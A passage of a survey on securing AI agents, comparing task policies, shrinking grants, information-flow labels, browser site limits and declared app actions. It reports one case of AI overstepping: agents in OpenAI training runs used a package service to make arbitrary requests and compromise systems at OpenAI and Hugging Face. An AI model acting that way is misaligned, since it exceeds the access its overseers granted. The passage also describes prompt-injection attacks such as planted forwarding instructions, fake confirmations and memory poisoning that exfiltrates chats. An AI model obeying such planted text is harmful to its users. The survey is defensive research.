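subject: the user
actor:   the user's phone agent
scope:   read mail
expires: in 10 minutes
```

The service can then apply different rules to the agent than to the user, and its logs can show both names. If one agent passes a task to another, the token can list the earlier agents. Under the standard, services should treat those earlier names as information only and base their decisions on the user and the current actor.

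Standards bodies are still working out how to apply this to AI agents. Under a draft submitted to the IETF in 2025, the user would approve a specific, named agent, and the agent would have to prove its identity before getting the token. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proposed a project on applying existing identity standards, including OAuth, to software and AI agents.

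Many websites offer only a sign-in form, a gap that password managers have begun to fill. *1Password's new solution mitigates the security risks of AI agent account access* (McNeal, 2026) describes a product launched in October 2026. When an agent reaches a sign-in form, it proves its identity to 1Password with a digital key. The user sees which login the agent is requesting and why. If the user approves, 1Password fills in the form itself and removes the password once the site accepts it, so the agent can't read or reuse it.

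Like a credential proxy, this protects the password but doesn't limit what the agent can do after signing in. The agent has identified itself to 1Password, but an ordinary sign-in form doesn't pass that identity on to the website.

### Authority for one task

Even a well-chosen token can allow too much. The same agent might sort newsletters in the morning and look for a hotel booking in the afternoon, and it needs different rights for each. Combining the proposals so far with a policy for each task gives a simple rule. Let *U* be the set of actions the user may take, *A* the set granted to the agent and *T* the set that the current task allows. The agent's effective authority *E* is what all three have in common:

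> *E* = *U* ∩ *A* ∩ *T*

Suppose the hotel agent also works for the user's partner, so its grant covers both mailboxes. The user lets it read and send mail and send texts, but has not given it access to the bank. For this task, a policy lets it search mail for "hotel", open the results and text one friend.

| Action | In *U*? | In *A*? | In *T*? | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search the user's mail for "hotel" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
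| Text the friend | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Search the partner's mail for "hotel" | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Forward private messages to the stranger | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Transfer money from the user's bank | Yes | No | No | No |

Checking *U* stops the search of the partner's mailbox, which is a standard confused-deputy case. The stranger's forwarding request passes the checks on both *U* and *A*, and only the task policy blocks it.

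*T* depends on what the user asked for, unlike the sandbox's check *S*(*a*). For a task like this, the runtime can set *T* before the agent opens any email, so the stranger can't influence it.

### Progent: a model writes the policy and a solver checks it

Few users would write *T* themselves by listing the permitted tool calls before every request. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write it. The system sits between an agent and its tools and checks each call against rules about the tool's name and arguments. A rule might allow a text message only if the recipient is the friend. By default, Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

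Shi and colleagues' main example is harder than the hotel booking, because the user asks the agent to do whatever a to-do email tells it to. Progent handles the task like this:

1. From the request alone, the model writes a policy that allows only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent mail, posted to the user on the chat service Slack. The model proposes adding the tools for this. The change widens the policy, so it needs approval.
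3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the model limits posting to that name. This narrows the policy, so it takes effect automatically.
4. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox. If the model is fooled and proposes allowing outgoing mail, the proposal is another widening, and the approver can refuse it.

An ordinary program, not a language model, decides whether a change widens the policy. Write *C*(*P*) for the set of calls that policy *P* allows. A new policy *P*′ takes effect without approval only if

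> *C*(*P*′) ⊆ *C*(*P*)

Progent tests this with an SMT solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. The solver checks whether *P*′ would allow any call that *P* would block. If so, the change needs approval. Between approvals, the set of permitted calls can therefore only shrink or stay the same, whatever the model has read.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, chat and office tasks, Progent cut the success rate of attacks on a GPT-4o agent from 39.9 to 1.0 percent. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3 to 3.9 percent. The agents did their legitimate tasks about as well as before.

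These figures come from runs in which the approver accepted every widening, to imitate a careless user. They show that the model wrote good policies, but they are weak evidence for the solver's guarantee, since nobody refused anything. The first policy, with no later updates, brought the AgentDojo rate down to 2.5 percent, and human review of the policies brought it to zero. Only 6 percent of updates on AgentDojo needed approval, so the reviewer's workload was fairly small.

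GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones resist more attacks on their own. Progent still helped with Claude Sonnet 4, reducing the attack success rate from 6.8 to 0.5 percent.

When Progent combines several policies, it applies fixed rules from a company, developer or user first, rather than computing a plain intersection. If one of these rules explicitly allows a call, Progent never checks the task policy. In the AgentDojo tests, the researchers used such rules to allow non-sensitive read-only tools in every task. This is convenient, but a broad "allow" rule at the top removes the protection of *T* for the calls it covers.

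### Lingering Authority: rights that end with the step

A policy set for a whole task can also grant access for longer than the agent needs it. Once the hotel agent has found the address, it no longer needs the mailbox, but a fixed policy would leave the mailbox open until the agent has sent the text. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents PORTICO, a monitor for coding agents that withdraws such access during the task.

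PORTICO starts from a written contract. The contract lists what the agent can use from the beginning, what it may request later, which events end each loan and what is always forbidden. In one example, the agent has to add a timeout setting to one file and carry it over into a second:

1. The agent starts with access to the first file and its test.
2. It requests the second file. The contract permits this, so PORTICO issues a handle, an opaque reference that works only for that file, that kind of access and that part of the task.
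3. The agent reads and edits the second file through handles.
4. The test passes, and PORTICO cancels the handles and removes them from the agent's list of options.
5. If the agent tries an old handle again, PORTICO refuses it.

The file's name may still be in the context, but the name alone isn't enough to open the file. Hardy wanted the same property from capabilities. PORTICO also ignores any claim by the model that a step is finished. Only events from a trusted source, such as a test that the monitor ran itself or an approval from an authenticated person, can end or renew a grant.

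Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that issued the same grants at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both completed all ten runs. When the agent then tried to reread a file it no longer needed, PORTICO refused all ten times, while the other version always allowed it. In six further cases that staged a forbidden write after the grant had ended, PORTICO blocked every write and the other version executed them all.

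These tests show that withdrawal works as designed, but not how often an agent would misuse leftover rights in practice, because each attempt was staged. In 14 tasks on real Python projects, every setup finished without a violation, including one with unrestricted access.

Withdrawing access also lowers the completion rate. In a set of coding tasks that needed extra access partway through, agents completed 161 of 185 runs with PORTICO and 180 with a fixed allowlist. Some runs failed because the grants were too narrow or the contract offered no way to request what the agent needed. A version with no way to request more access succeeded in only 21 percent of runs.

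### Writing a policy from a vague request

All of this depends on turning a user's request into a list of permitted actions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, explains why that is harder for agents than for apps. A developer can choose an app's permissions in advance, but an agent's task isn't known until the user requests it, and it may change as the agent learns more.

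Ordinary requests also use words that a permission system doesn't define. If a user asks an agent not to share anything sensitive, someone has to decide what "sensitive" covers. Ideally, the formal policy and the user's sentence would agree on every decision the agent might face, but nobody can check this completely because the sentence is ambiguous. The paper concludes that a policy written by a language model isn't guaranteed to be correct or as narrow as it should be, even if a perfectly reliable program enforces it.

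*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises related objections to Progent. People make mistakes when they write policies by hand, and text planted in a tool's result might lead the update mechanism to loosen the limits. Shi and colleagues' design requires approval to loosen them, which answers the second objection only if the approver notices and refuses. They acknowledge that careless approvals and ambiguous requests can leave an agent with too much authority.

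Approval is also awkward for a task such as answering everyone who wrote about a party, because the policy must be widened for each new guest. The user can approve guests one at a time, which is tedious, or approve them all at once, which may include the stranger.

Supporters of task policies can reply that an imperfect policy is much better than none, and Progent's results support this. Many requests are also similar, so people could write good policies once and reuse them. Santos-Grueiro reports that eight templates reproduced 35 of 36 contract structures held back for testing. This is encouraging for coding tasks, but the study did not measure how long people take to write or review a contract.

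### Coarse scopes

Even a perfect policy needs a mechanism to enforce it. Gmail offers one scope for reading mail and another for sending it, but none for "messages about my hotel", so an agent that needs the details of one booking can get a token that gives it access to years of correspondence.

Services could offer finer permissions. A 2023 IETF standard, Rich Authorization Requests, lets an application request permission for something as specific as a payment of a stated amount to a stated recipient. But each service has to define and check such details itself, and an agent's developer can't make it do so.

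In the meantime, the agent runtime can apply narrower rules like those Progent uses, while a credential proxy holds the broad token. The service would still accept any request made with the token, so the user has to trust the runtime to check every call and keep the token safe.

This approach requires calls that a program can read. Progent handles only text, and Shi and colleagues leave agents that click on a screen to future work. They suggest that a policy might confine clicks to the part of the screen that shows a permitted app. That would not help much with the hotel booking, because the mail app's search box and forward button are in the same part of the screen. A rule can separate the two only if apps offer searching and forwarding as distinct operations.

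### Misuse inside the grant

An agent can also do harm using only the rights it needs. Shi and colleagues say that Progent cannot stop such attacks. Their example is a seller who plants text that makes an agent prefer the seller's product to other valid choices. The agent was supposed to choose a product, so none of its tool calls breaks a rule.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a more serious case from OpenAI's internal training and evaluation runs. Agents with access to a service for downloading software packages used it to make arbitrary internet requests, and went on to compromise systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The paper treats this as a failure to limit authority properly, because the service could do far more than fetch packages.

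The hotel booking task gives the agent no such unneeded authority to remove. Suppose the stranger drops the request to forward private messages and instead sends a fake booking confirmation with a different address. The agent searches for "hotel", opens the fake email and texts the wrong address to the friend. Every step is in *U*, *A* and *T*, and a smaller grant would make the task impossible. The policy could limit the text to a single postal address, but the stranger's address would pass that check too. To detect the wrong address, the runtime would have to track which email it came from and whether that email's sender is trusted, and a list of permitted calls doesn't record either.

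## The view that controls must follow data through the model

A phone keeps the mail app's memory separate from the messaging app's. An agent that uses both apps has no such separation, because everything it reads goes into one context. Supporters of information flow control want the runtime to supply the missing boundary by tracking where each recipient or address came from and checking that record before every tool call. A list of permitted calls doesn't track where these values came from.

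### One context as shared memory

In *IsolateGPT*, Wu, Roesner and colleagues (2024) treat the context as memory shared by all of an assistant's add-on apps. The runtime loads every app's description into it, along with past conversation and whatever the apps return. In one of their tests, a user asks for the cheaper of two rides. One ride app includes an instruction to add $10 to the other app's fare, and the model follows it, although neither app has touched the other's files or process.

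Sharing data can also do harm without an attacker. In another test, a user tells a health app about recent heart surgery and later books a flight through a travel app. The travel app asks for personal information without saying what kind, and the model gives it the user's medical history.

Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, compare this with an old weakness of computers, which store code and data in the same memory, so attackers can try to pass one off as the other. The problem gets worse when an agent saves notes for later. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on ChatGPT's Mac app in which planted text from a website or document got into the app's saved memories. From then on, the app hid the user's conversations in the address of an invisible image and so sent them to the attacker's server. Zou and colleagues point out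 that system-call checks miss this too, because a file written from a poisoned memory looks like any other file.

### A separate model for each app

IsolateGPT applies the mobile sandbox to this problem almost literally. Each app gets its own process, its own memory and its own copy of the language model. A central hub connects them:

1. The hub receives the user's request, plans which apps it needs and starts the main one.
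2. If that app needs help, it asks the hub for a function, such as fetching a file. It doesn't learn which other app will provide it.
3. The hub checks the request against its original plan and asks the user for permission, adding a warning if the plan didn't include this step.
4. Ordinary code, not a model, checks the format of the message and passes it on.

Wu and colleagues ran 1,598 attacks in which apps tried to take over other apps or steal data. With GPT-4 and no isolation, 20.2 percent succeeded. With isolation, 7.6 percent reached a permission dialog, which always carried a warning. Those attacks work only if the user approves, so the two percentages are not directly comparable. Isolation did not reduce the share of ordinary requests the system answered correctly, and it added less than 30 percent to the running time for about three quarters of them.

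This design doesn't protect an app from the content it handles itself, and Wu and colleagues exclude such attacks from their scope. In the hotel example, the stranger's email, the private messages and the forward button all belong to the mail app. The mail app's model would read the planted sentence and could try to send the mail. IsolateGPT requires the user's consent before an app sends email, so the user would be the only remaining check.

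Zhang, Su and colleagues divide the agent by task instead. A permanent agent keeps the user's profile, and a new agent handles each task with only the data it needs. The runtime then discards the task agent, so planted instructions can still do damage during the current task but can't carry over to the next one.

### A planner that never reads and a reader that cannot act

A better place to divide the agent is between reading and acting. The software developer Simon Willison proposed this division in 2023 as the Dual LLM pattern, which uses two models or two copies of one model.

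The planner receives the user's request and chooses the tool calls, but never receives untrusted text. The runtime stores that text in variables and gives the planner only their names. When the text needs interpreting, the runtime passes it to the reader, a model with no tools, and stores the reader's answer in another variable. The planner can pass this variable to a tool without receiving its contents.

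If the stranger's email fools the reader, the reader can only return a bad answer, because it has no way to send anything. The staged sandboxes that Wang and Zheng propose could enforce this split.

### CaMeL: a plan written as a program

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, has the planner write its plan as code. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the code and enforces the security policy. For the hotel booking, the program could look like this, in simplified form:

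```
emails  = search_mail("hotel")
address = ask_reader(emails, "What is the address of the booked hotel?")
send_text(to = friend, message = address)
```

The system would handle the task in these steps:

1. The planner writes all three lines from the user's request and the list of tools, before anyone opens an email.
2. The interpreter runs the search and stores the results, with a label saying that they came from the mailbox and are untrusted.
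3. The interpreter gives the emails to the reader and stores its answer. The answer gets the same label, because it came from the same emails.
4. Before sending the text, the interpreter checks the labels against the policy. The recipient came from the user's request, so the call can go ahead.

The search results include the stranger's email, but the planner never receives it. The program has no line that forwards mail, and the email cannot add one.

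The drawback is that the plan is rigid. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) explain in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that a CaMeL plan can't depend on results the agent gets along the way. If the booking email says the hotel has moved and gives a link to the new address, the program above has no line for opening the link.

### Labels and the rule for combining them

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that lets the planner adapt as it goes. FIDES attaches two labels to each piece of data. An integrity label marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label lists the people who may read it.

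When data *z* comes from *x* and *y*, it takes on the restrictions of both:

> label(*z*) = label(*x*) ⊔ label(*y*)

The symbol ⊔ stands for combining two labels. Trusted data combined with untrusted data becomes untrusted. Combining two lists of readers keeps only the names on both. If the user and the hotel may read one email, and the user and a doctor may read another, only the user may read a summary of the two.

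A model's output gets the combined label of everything in its context, because nobody can reliably tell which parts of the context influenced the output. A single email from a stranger therefore makes everything the model writes afterwards untrusted.

The runtime checks the labels before each tool call. Kolluri and colleagues, a largely overlapping team, use two rules that work for most tools:

- **Trusted action:** The decision to make the call, and any argument that matters for safety, must come from trusted data.
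- **Permitted flow:** Everyone who will receive the data must be on its list of readers.

A call with serious consequences, such as changing a password, has to meet the trusted-action rule. A call that sends data out has to meet at least one of the two:

> send allowed only if (decision and recipient are trusted) OR (all recipients may read the data)

FIDES hides tool results in variables, as CaMeL does, but only those results that would make the context's label more restrictive. Its planner can open a variable and read the content. The context then takes on that content's label, which limits what the agent can do next.

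These checks cover data that the agent copies into a call, but not what an outsider can infer from whether a call happened. If an agent texts a friend only when it finds a booking, a friend who gets no text learns that there is no booking. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would mean blocking almost every outgoing call after the agent had accessed private data.

### The hotel booking with labels

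Costa and colleagues infer an email's readers from its sender and recipients. The booking confirmation therefore has two readers, the hotel and the user. The private messages have the user and the people the user was writing to. The two rules then give these results:

| Call | Decision and recipient trusted? | Recipient may read the data? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text the address to the friend | Yes, both come from the user's request | No | Allowed |
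| Forward private messages to the stranger | No, both come from the stranger's email | No | Blocked |

The friend isn't on the booking's list of readers, but the rule allows the text because the user asked for the address to go to the friend. A stricter rule that required both conditions would block the text until somebody added the friend to the list.

The forward can arise only if the planner opens the stranger's email. Opening it makes the context untrusted, so the runtime would then block both the forward and the text to the friend. An agent with labels but no hidden variables would read the email straight away and be unable to do either, which makes it safe but useless for this task. Hiding the email's contents lets the planner choose the right call while its context is still trusted.

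Unlike a task policy of the kind Progent writes, the label rules are general. Nobody had to mention hotels, friends or forwarding in advance.

### What the protection costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. They paired each ordinary task with planted instructions from an attacker who knew the agent's tools. By their count, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. Without label checks, 21 succeeded against FIDES, because its planner could still open a poisoned variable and continue. With the checks on, none succeeded against any of the designs.

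The next table shows the percentage of tasks each design completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Design (GPT-4o) | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| Variables the planner can't open, with checks | 48.0 | 44.0 | 56.3 | 35.2 |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

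Averaged over the four columns, the ordinary agent completed about 84 percent of tasks and FIDES about 50 percent. Few people would accept an assistant that failed at half of what they asked. Label checks without hidden variables completed even fewer tasks, about 42 percent.

Part of the loss came from GPT-4o, which mixed up variable names and made unnecessary calls that tainted its context. With o1, a stronger reasoning model from the same period, FIDES completed 68 percent of the travel tasks instead of 41. With the checks off, FIDES came within 6.3 percentage points of an ordinary agent also running on o1, so a capable model can work with hidden data fairly well. Newer models may well narrow the gap further.

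Kolluri and colleagues object to the comparison itself. An ordinary agent in a real product usually asks the user before it does anything important, whereas the benchmark lets it act freely. They therefore counted how many tasks each design could finish without asking anyone. On AgentDojo with the model o3-mini, the results were:

| Design (o3-mini) | Tasks finished with no approvals |
|---|---|
| Ordinary agent that must ask before important calls | 24.3% |
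| Ordinary agent with label checks | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | 59.1% |

Prudentia is their 2026 successor to FIDES. It gives the planner the labels and policies, so the planner can look for a plan that won't violate the policies. It also makes the planner justify opening a variable before doing so. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed about 19 approvals across the benchmark, compared with about 37 for FIDES. FIDES completed slightly more tasks, 75.7 percent against 73.2.

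This is a good reply to the objection that controls make an agent less useful, if the alternative is an agent that keeps asking for permission. It is less convincing if a company is willing to let a well-trained model act alone and accept a small risk of attack.

Kolluri and colleagues also tested Prudentia on WASP, a benchmark of attacks on agents that use copies of GitLab and Reddit. Planted text diverted an ordinary agent in 14.6 to 61.1 percent of cases, depending on the site and the model. It never diverted Prudentia, which also completed at least as many tasks and needed no approvals. But WASP's only user tasks, commenting on a post and upvoting one, are close to ideal for this kind of defense, because an agent can do both without reading what strangers wrote.

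### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

Separation is hardest when the agent has to read content to find out what to do. Costa and colleagues found that only 5 percent of office tasks and 10 percent of travel tasks in AgentDojo required this, compared with about 43 percent of Slack tasks and 44 percent of banking tasks. Many banking tasks ask the agent to open a file and follow its instructions, for example to pay a bill. FIDES deliberately blocks these tasks because an attacker could use such a file to make the agent send them money.

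FIDES offers a partial way around this. The planner can query the reader and restrict the answer to a fixed form, such as yes or no. If the user wants a calendar entry for any meeting request in the mail, the first query only checks whether there is one. A yes or no is very unlikely to carry a planted instruction, so the policy can let the planner see it. A second query then extracts the meeting's details into a variable, which the planner passes to the calendar without reading its contents. An attacker can still cause a false "yes" and get a bogus meeting into the calendar, but can't make the agent do anything else.

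The same method could work for the user who wants to answer everyone who wrote about a party, though no paper tests this case. The reader would classify each email as about the party or not, and the runtime would reply to the senders of those that are. A stranger could get a reply by writing about the party, but the recipient would then be untrusted, so the permitted-flow rule would limit the reply to what the stranger may read. By default, FIDES treats the user's own request as public, so the reply could include the user's standard answer but not the private mail, a distinction that a list of permitted recipients can't make.

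Prudentia also lets the user vouch for a piece of untrusted text. If an email contains ten tasks for the agent, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten calls. The planner then treats everything in the email as trusted, including any planted sentence the user overlooked.

### Who writes the labels

Two general rules covered the AgentDojo and WASP benchmarks, so this approach takes less policy writing than one that needs a separate list for each task. Labelling the data correctly is harder than writing the policies.

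Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, so they knew from the start where the planted text would be, which a real company wouldn't. A company can mark everything from outside as untrusted, which is safe but stops more legitimate work. The lists of readers are also guesses, because an email's sender and recipients may have shared it more widely. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that their labels would miss this.

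Labels also have to last as long as the data. Zou and colleagues propose that an agent's long-term memory keep a label on every item, so that the agent doesn't treat a summary of a stranger's web page as a trusted fact a month later.

If an agent reads from many sources, its outputs soon carry the restrictions of all of them, and the runtime can hardly allow anything. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this label explosion and describes tracking labels through a model as an open problem. Researchers could measure how much each input affects the output, for example by removing it and seeing whether the agent's action changes, or they could study the model's internal workings. Some have tried rerunning the model on only the inputs that seem to matter, which gives a less restrictive label. These methods would make labels more useful, but an estimate of influence is a weaker basis for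 a guarantee than the rule that an output carries the restrictions of every input.

CaMeL, FIDES and Prudentia all treat the user, the planner and the tools as trusted, so even perfect labels would not protect against a malicious skill with a false description. IsolateGPT treats every app as untrusted, so the two approaches would work well together.

### False content in the right place

The fake booking confirmation, which defeated the task policy, is also a more serious problem for labels. The runtime labels the wrong address as untrusted, but the rules must let an untrusted message go to a trusted recipient because every address in the mailbox is untrusted.

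*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes the general point that hostile data can corrupt a tool's arguments even if the agent never follows an outside instruction. Costa and colleagues give an example in which an email tells the reader to return an empty summary. Their count of zero successful attacks leaves out cases that only changed text without altering the agent's calls or leaking private data. AgentDojo's scoring recorded three successes against FIDES with checks on, but Costa and colleagues examined these and decided that none was a real breach of policy. That is reasonable for a test of their rules, but an attack that breaks no rule could still do harm, such as sending a user's friend to the wrong hotel.

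A stricter policy could require the message to be trusted too, but that helps only if the runtime can tell which emails to trust. Mail systems can often verify which domain an email came from, so the runtime could trust addresses from the company the user booked with and reject the rest. Costa and colleagues suggest something similar for password-reset links, where a planner would return only links from trusted senders. FIDES's formal model also allows a label that lists everyone who might have written a piece of data. If the reader took an address from the real and fake confirmations together, its label would list both writers, so the runtime would need to give the reader each email separately.

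This would defeat the stranger's fake confirmation, unless the stranger had broken into the booking company's mail system. It would also stop the agent from using a genuine address that the user's partner had forwarded. A verified sender can still be wrong or dishonest, because verification proves only where a message came from.

### Limits on sites in Chrome

Browsers have long used the same-origin policy to stop one website from reading another's data. An origin is roughly a website's address. An agent that reads several sites into one context can carry data between them, and researchers made four of seven browser agents do so, according to Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026). Such transfers could do more harm now that Google's agent can use the accounts a person is signed in to, as Sood (2026) reports in *Gemini Spark now works with Chrome*.

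Google extended the old separation to agents by limiting them to sites relevant to the task. TechBriefly's *google uses gemini critic model to monitor chrome agents* (2025) explains that each task has one set of origins the agent may only read and another where it may also act. Google says in TechCrunch's *Google details security measures for Chrome's agentic features* that the browser can keep anything outside the readable set from reaching the model.

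Google also added a second model that checks whether each planned action serves the user's goal. 9to5Google reports that this model sees only a description of the action, not raw web content, so text on a web page can't reach it directly. If it repeatedly rejects the planner's proposals, the browser hands control back to the user. Keeping untrusted text away from the approving model is close to the Dual LLM idea, except that Chrome's planner still reads the page.

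Site limits would stop the stranger's email from sending the agent to the user's bank, but they do less inside the mailbox. If the agent has to type in the mail site's search box, it presumably needs permission to act on that site, which also has the forward button.

### ceLLMate and the meaning of a click

Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *ceLLMate*, separate searching from forwarding by looking at what the browser sends. A rule about clicks is almost impossible to write, because the same spot on the screen can mean "open" on one page and "delete" on the next. But a click that changes anything on a website normally leads to an HTTP request, the message a browser sends to a web server, and such a request has a clear meaning. ceLLMate, an extension for Chrome, checks these requests:

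1. A website's developer publishes an "agent sitemap", which lists the site's requests and says what each one does, such as viewing a cart or placing an order.
2. The developer or another trusted party writes a set of policies. One might allow orders up to a chosen amount.
3. A language model picks the policies that fit the user's task. It sees the user's request and the policy descriptions but no web content, so a planted sentence can't affect its choice.
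4. The user confirms the selection, and the extension blocks every request it doesn't cover.

In tests on shopping, travel and software-development sites, three leading models chose the right policies for at least 94 percent of tasks. They were less reliable at filling in details such as a spending limit. In the shopping tasks that needed such details, they got both the policies and the details right 81 to 97 percent of the time.

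To test ceLLMate's blocking, Meng and colleagues wrote 12 scripts that behaved like a fully hijacked agent on GitLab. Among other things, the scripts tried to steal access tokens, delete projects and add an attacker as a collaborator. ceLLMate blocked all of them while a policy for reading and commenting on issues was active. This shows that the extension enforces its policies, but every script tried something the policy plainly ruled out. Pages took 7 to 15 percent longer to load with the extension.

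ceLLMate doesn't track data. Meng and colleagues say that it can't tell whether untrusted text led to a request, or judge the content of a comment it permits. A site could combine the two approaches, with labels to track what the agent has read and request checks to establish what it is about to do. An extension of CaMeL to agents that work a screen already exists, but according to Meng and colleagues an attacker can still rearrange what is on the screen so that the agent takes a valid but unintended branch of its plan.

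All of this depends on websites describing what their requests do. Meng and colleagues built their GitLab sitemap by hand, with 51 entries, and they expect developers to maintain such lists much as they maintain other security settings. Without a sitemap, the browser has the request but no description of what it does. Labeling is harder for a phone agent that taps through the mail app, because no browser extension has access to the app's requests. The agent's runtime receives a screenshot that combines the stranger's text and the app's own buttons in one image, and it must tell them apart before it can label either.

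## The view that apps should offer agents declared actions

A mail app's developer knows which words on the screen came from a stranger and which button forwards a message, but an agent working from screenshots has to infer both. Apple and Google have each built a way for developers to supply this knowledge by declaring actions, such as searching the mailbox, that an agent calls through the operating system. Supporters argue that the mobile security model can still work if agents use declared actions, because the developer again decides what others may do with the app and the platform again checks each request.

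### Function calls and taps

Google's *Overview of AppFunctions* gives the example of a mail app operation, searchEmails, that takes a search term and returns a list of email summaries. An agent could get much the same result by opening the app, typing in the search box and reading the screen, but the developer and the platform could then check less.

| | Declared action | Screen driving |
|---|---|---|
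| What the agent sends | An operation's name and arguments | Taps, swipes and text |
| What the agent gets back | A result in a fixed format | A picture of the screen |
| What the developer has agreed to | Agents' use of this operation | People's use of the app |
| What the platform can check | The agent, the app and the operation | The agent and the app |

In the consent rule, the developer's and the platform's checks, D(*a*) and P(*a*), apply to an action *a*. When an agent taps, *a* is a touch at some position on the screen, so the platform can't tell searching from forwarding, and the developer has agreed only to put a button there for people to use. When an agent calls a declared action, *a* is something like "search mail for hotel", so D and P can depend on what the agent is doing. A planted email can still influence the agent's own term, G.

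Google similarly tells developers in *Connect your app to the Android intelligence system* that they are "fully in control" of declared actions, while the preinstalled assistant is in control when it operates an app through its screen.

Developers do have one way to stop agents from operating their apps through the screen. Android lets an app mark a window as secure, which blocks screenshots of it. *Blind Gods and Broken Screens* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that this flag stopped Doubao Mobile Assistant, a commercial agent built into the phone's system, from capturing protected pages. But the flag covers everything in the window, so the developer of a mail app couldn't use it to let an agent search messages but not forward them.

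### Siri and App Intents in iOS 27

Apple's framework for declared actions is App Intents. Apple's *Secure your app* (2026), session 347 at the company's WWDC developer conference, explains how Siri uses it:

1. A developer writes an intent, such as "delete photo", and adopts one of Apple's schemas for it. A schema is a standard description of a common action. The intent then becomes a tool for Siri's model.
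2. When the user asks for something, the model chooses an intent and fills in its arguments.
3. Before the intent runs, the system estimates the risk from fixed information about the action and from the current state of the system.
4. If the risk is high, the system asks the user to confirm. If the user declines, the intent never runs.
5. Otherwise the app carries out the action in its own process or in one of its extensions, as Cassinelli explains in *WWDC26 Sessions*.

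Siri therefore never needs to open the app's files. The only callers Apple names are Siri, Spotlight search and the Shortcuts app, which are all parts of its own system.

The app receives little information about the request. In Apple's example, the code for deleting photos gets a list of the photos, with no field for the user's words or anything else the model read. The app can check that the photos exist, but it can't tell whether the request came from the user or from a planted message.

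Apple, not the developer, decides how risky a schema is. Actions that delete things, send data out or change shared content rank as riskier, and the system is more likely to ask the user to confirm them. Apple explains that even setting a timer can need confirmation, because the model writes the timer's optional text label. A planted instruction could make the model write another instruction in the label, which would re-enter the context when the user next asked Siri to list the timers. The system therefore considers the situation in which the model calls an action as well as the schema's risk.

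Siri works from the lock screen, so someone who picks up a locked phone could try to use an app through Siri. Each schema has a default rule on whether the user must unlock the phone first. Developers can make the rule stricter, but if they try to loosen it, the app won't build. For an intent without a schema, the developer sets the rule.

### Apple's advice on prompt injection

In Session 347, Apple also advises developers who build their own agents to start with deterministic protections, which are fixed limits that work the same way every time, before adding protections that depend on a model's behaviour. Deterministic protections are easier for developers to audit and reason about.

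The example is a social app for tea drinkers with an agent that organises tea parties. Apple first has the developer list everything the model reads and mark what outsiders can write. Friends' posts count as untrusted, and so do calendar entries, because anyone can send an invitation. The developer then lists what harm each tool could do if misused. Ordering tea can cost the user money, posting publicly can leak private information, and deleting a photo can be irreversible.

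Apple separates two effects of a planted instruction. In "data poisoning", the agent takes the right action with the wrong details, such as sending the attacker a message meant for the user's mother. In "action poisoning", it takes the wrong action. For example, when asked to summarize an email, the model might instead open the attacker's web page with the email's text in the address.

Apple's framework for building agents, Foundation Models, lets developers add checks at fixed points in the agent loop. One check runs before every tool call. The tea app uses it to ask the user before ordering anything, and if the user says no, the tool doesn't run. Another check runs each time before the model receives its input. Developers can use it to remove personal details or put markers around untrusted text. Apple calls the markers a probabilistic defense because an attacker may find wording that defeats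 them.

The framework guarantees that these checks run, but their effectiveness depends on how the developer writes them. A filter for personal details misses whatever it doesn't recognise, and a confirmation works only if the user reads it. Apple gave no figures for how many attacks its measures stop. It called prompt injection an active area of research and told developers to aim to reduce the risk.

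### AppFunctions on Android

Google's equivalent, AppFunctions, is available on Android 16 and later. A developer marks the functions that agents may use, and Google's library generates a file describing them. Android indexes this file, and an agent searches the index for a function that fits the user's request.

utzcoz (2026), in *Android Intelligent OS Core Modules*, traced what happens to a call in Android's source code. Android first confirms that the caller is the app it claims to be. It then checks the employer's policy on a managed phone, the agent's permission to reach this app and whether the function is switched on. Only after that does it start the app's service and pass on the call. This is the platform's consent in working form, and the switch gives the developer a way to withdraw consent later.

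An app can call its own functions, but to call another app's functions it needs a permission that Android grants only to authorised system assistants. Android also keeps a list of approved agents and, according to utzcoz, identifies each by its name and signing certificate, so another app can't pass as Gemini by copying its name. Gemini's use of AppFunctions is in developer preview, and until Google's console shows an app as published, only its listed testers can use its functions with Gemini.

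From Android 17 on, Google's *android.app.appfunctions* always leaves the caller's name blank, so developers can't tell which agent is calling their app. Google also urges them to treat all callers alike. A developer therefore consents to an operation without approving the particular agent that requests it.

The user's consent covers a whole app. By default, Android gives an authorised agent "always allow" access when the app is installed, according to Google's *AppFunctionManager*. Version 37.2 of Android's developer interface lets an app opt out of that default, so that the user has a say when the agent wants access. Google's *API Diff Specification* (2026) dates this version's list of changes to August 2026. The version also adds settings screens that show which agents can reach which apps, and sessions in which one approval can cover an agent's repeated use of an app for a whole task.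 Google's *AppInteractionSession* says that a session closes automatically after a maximum time.

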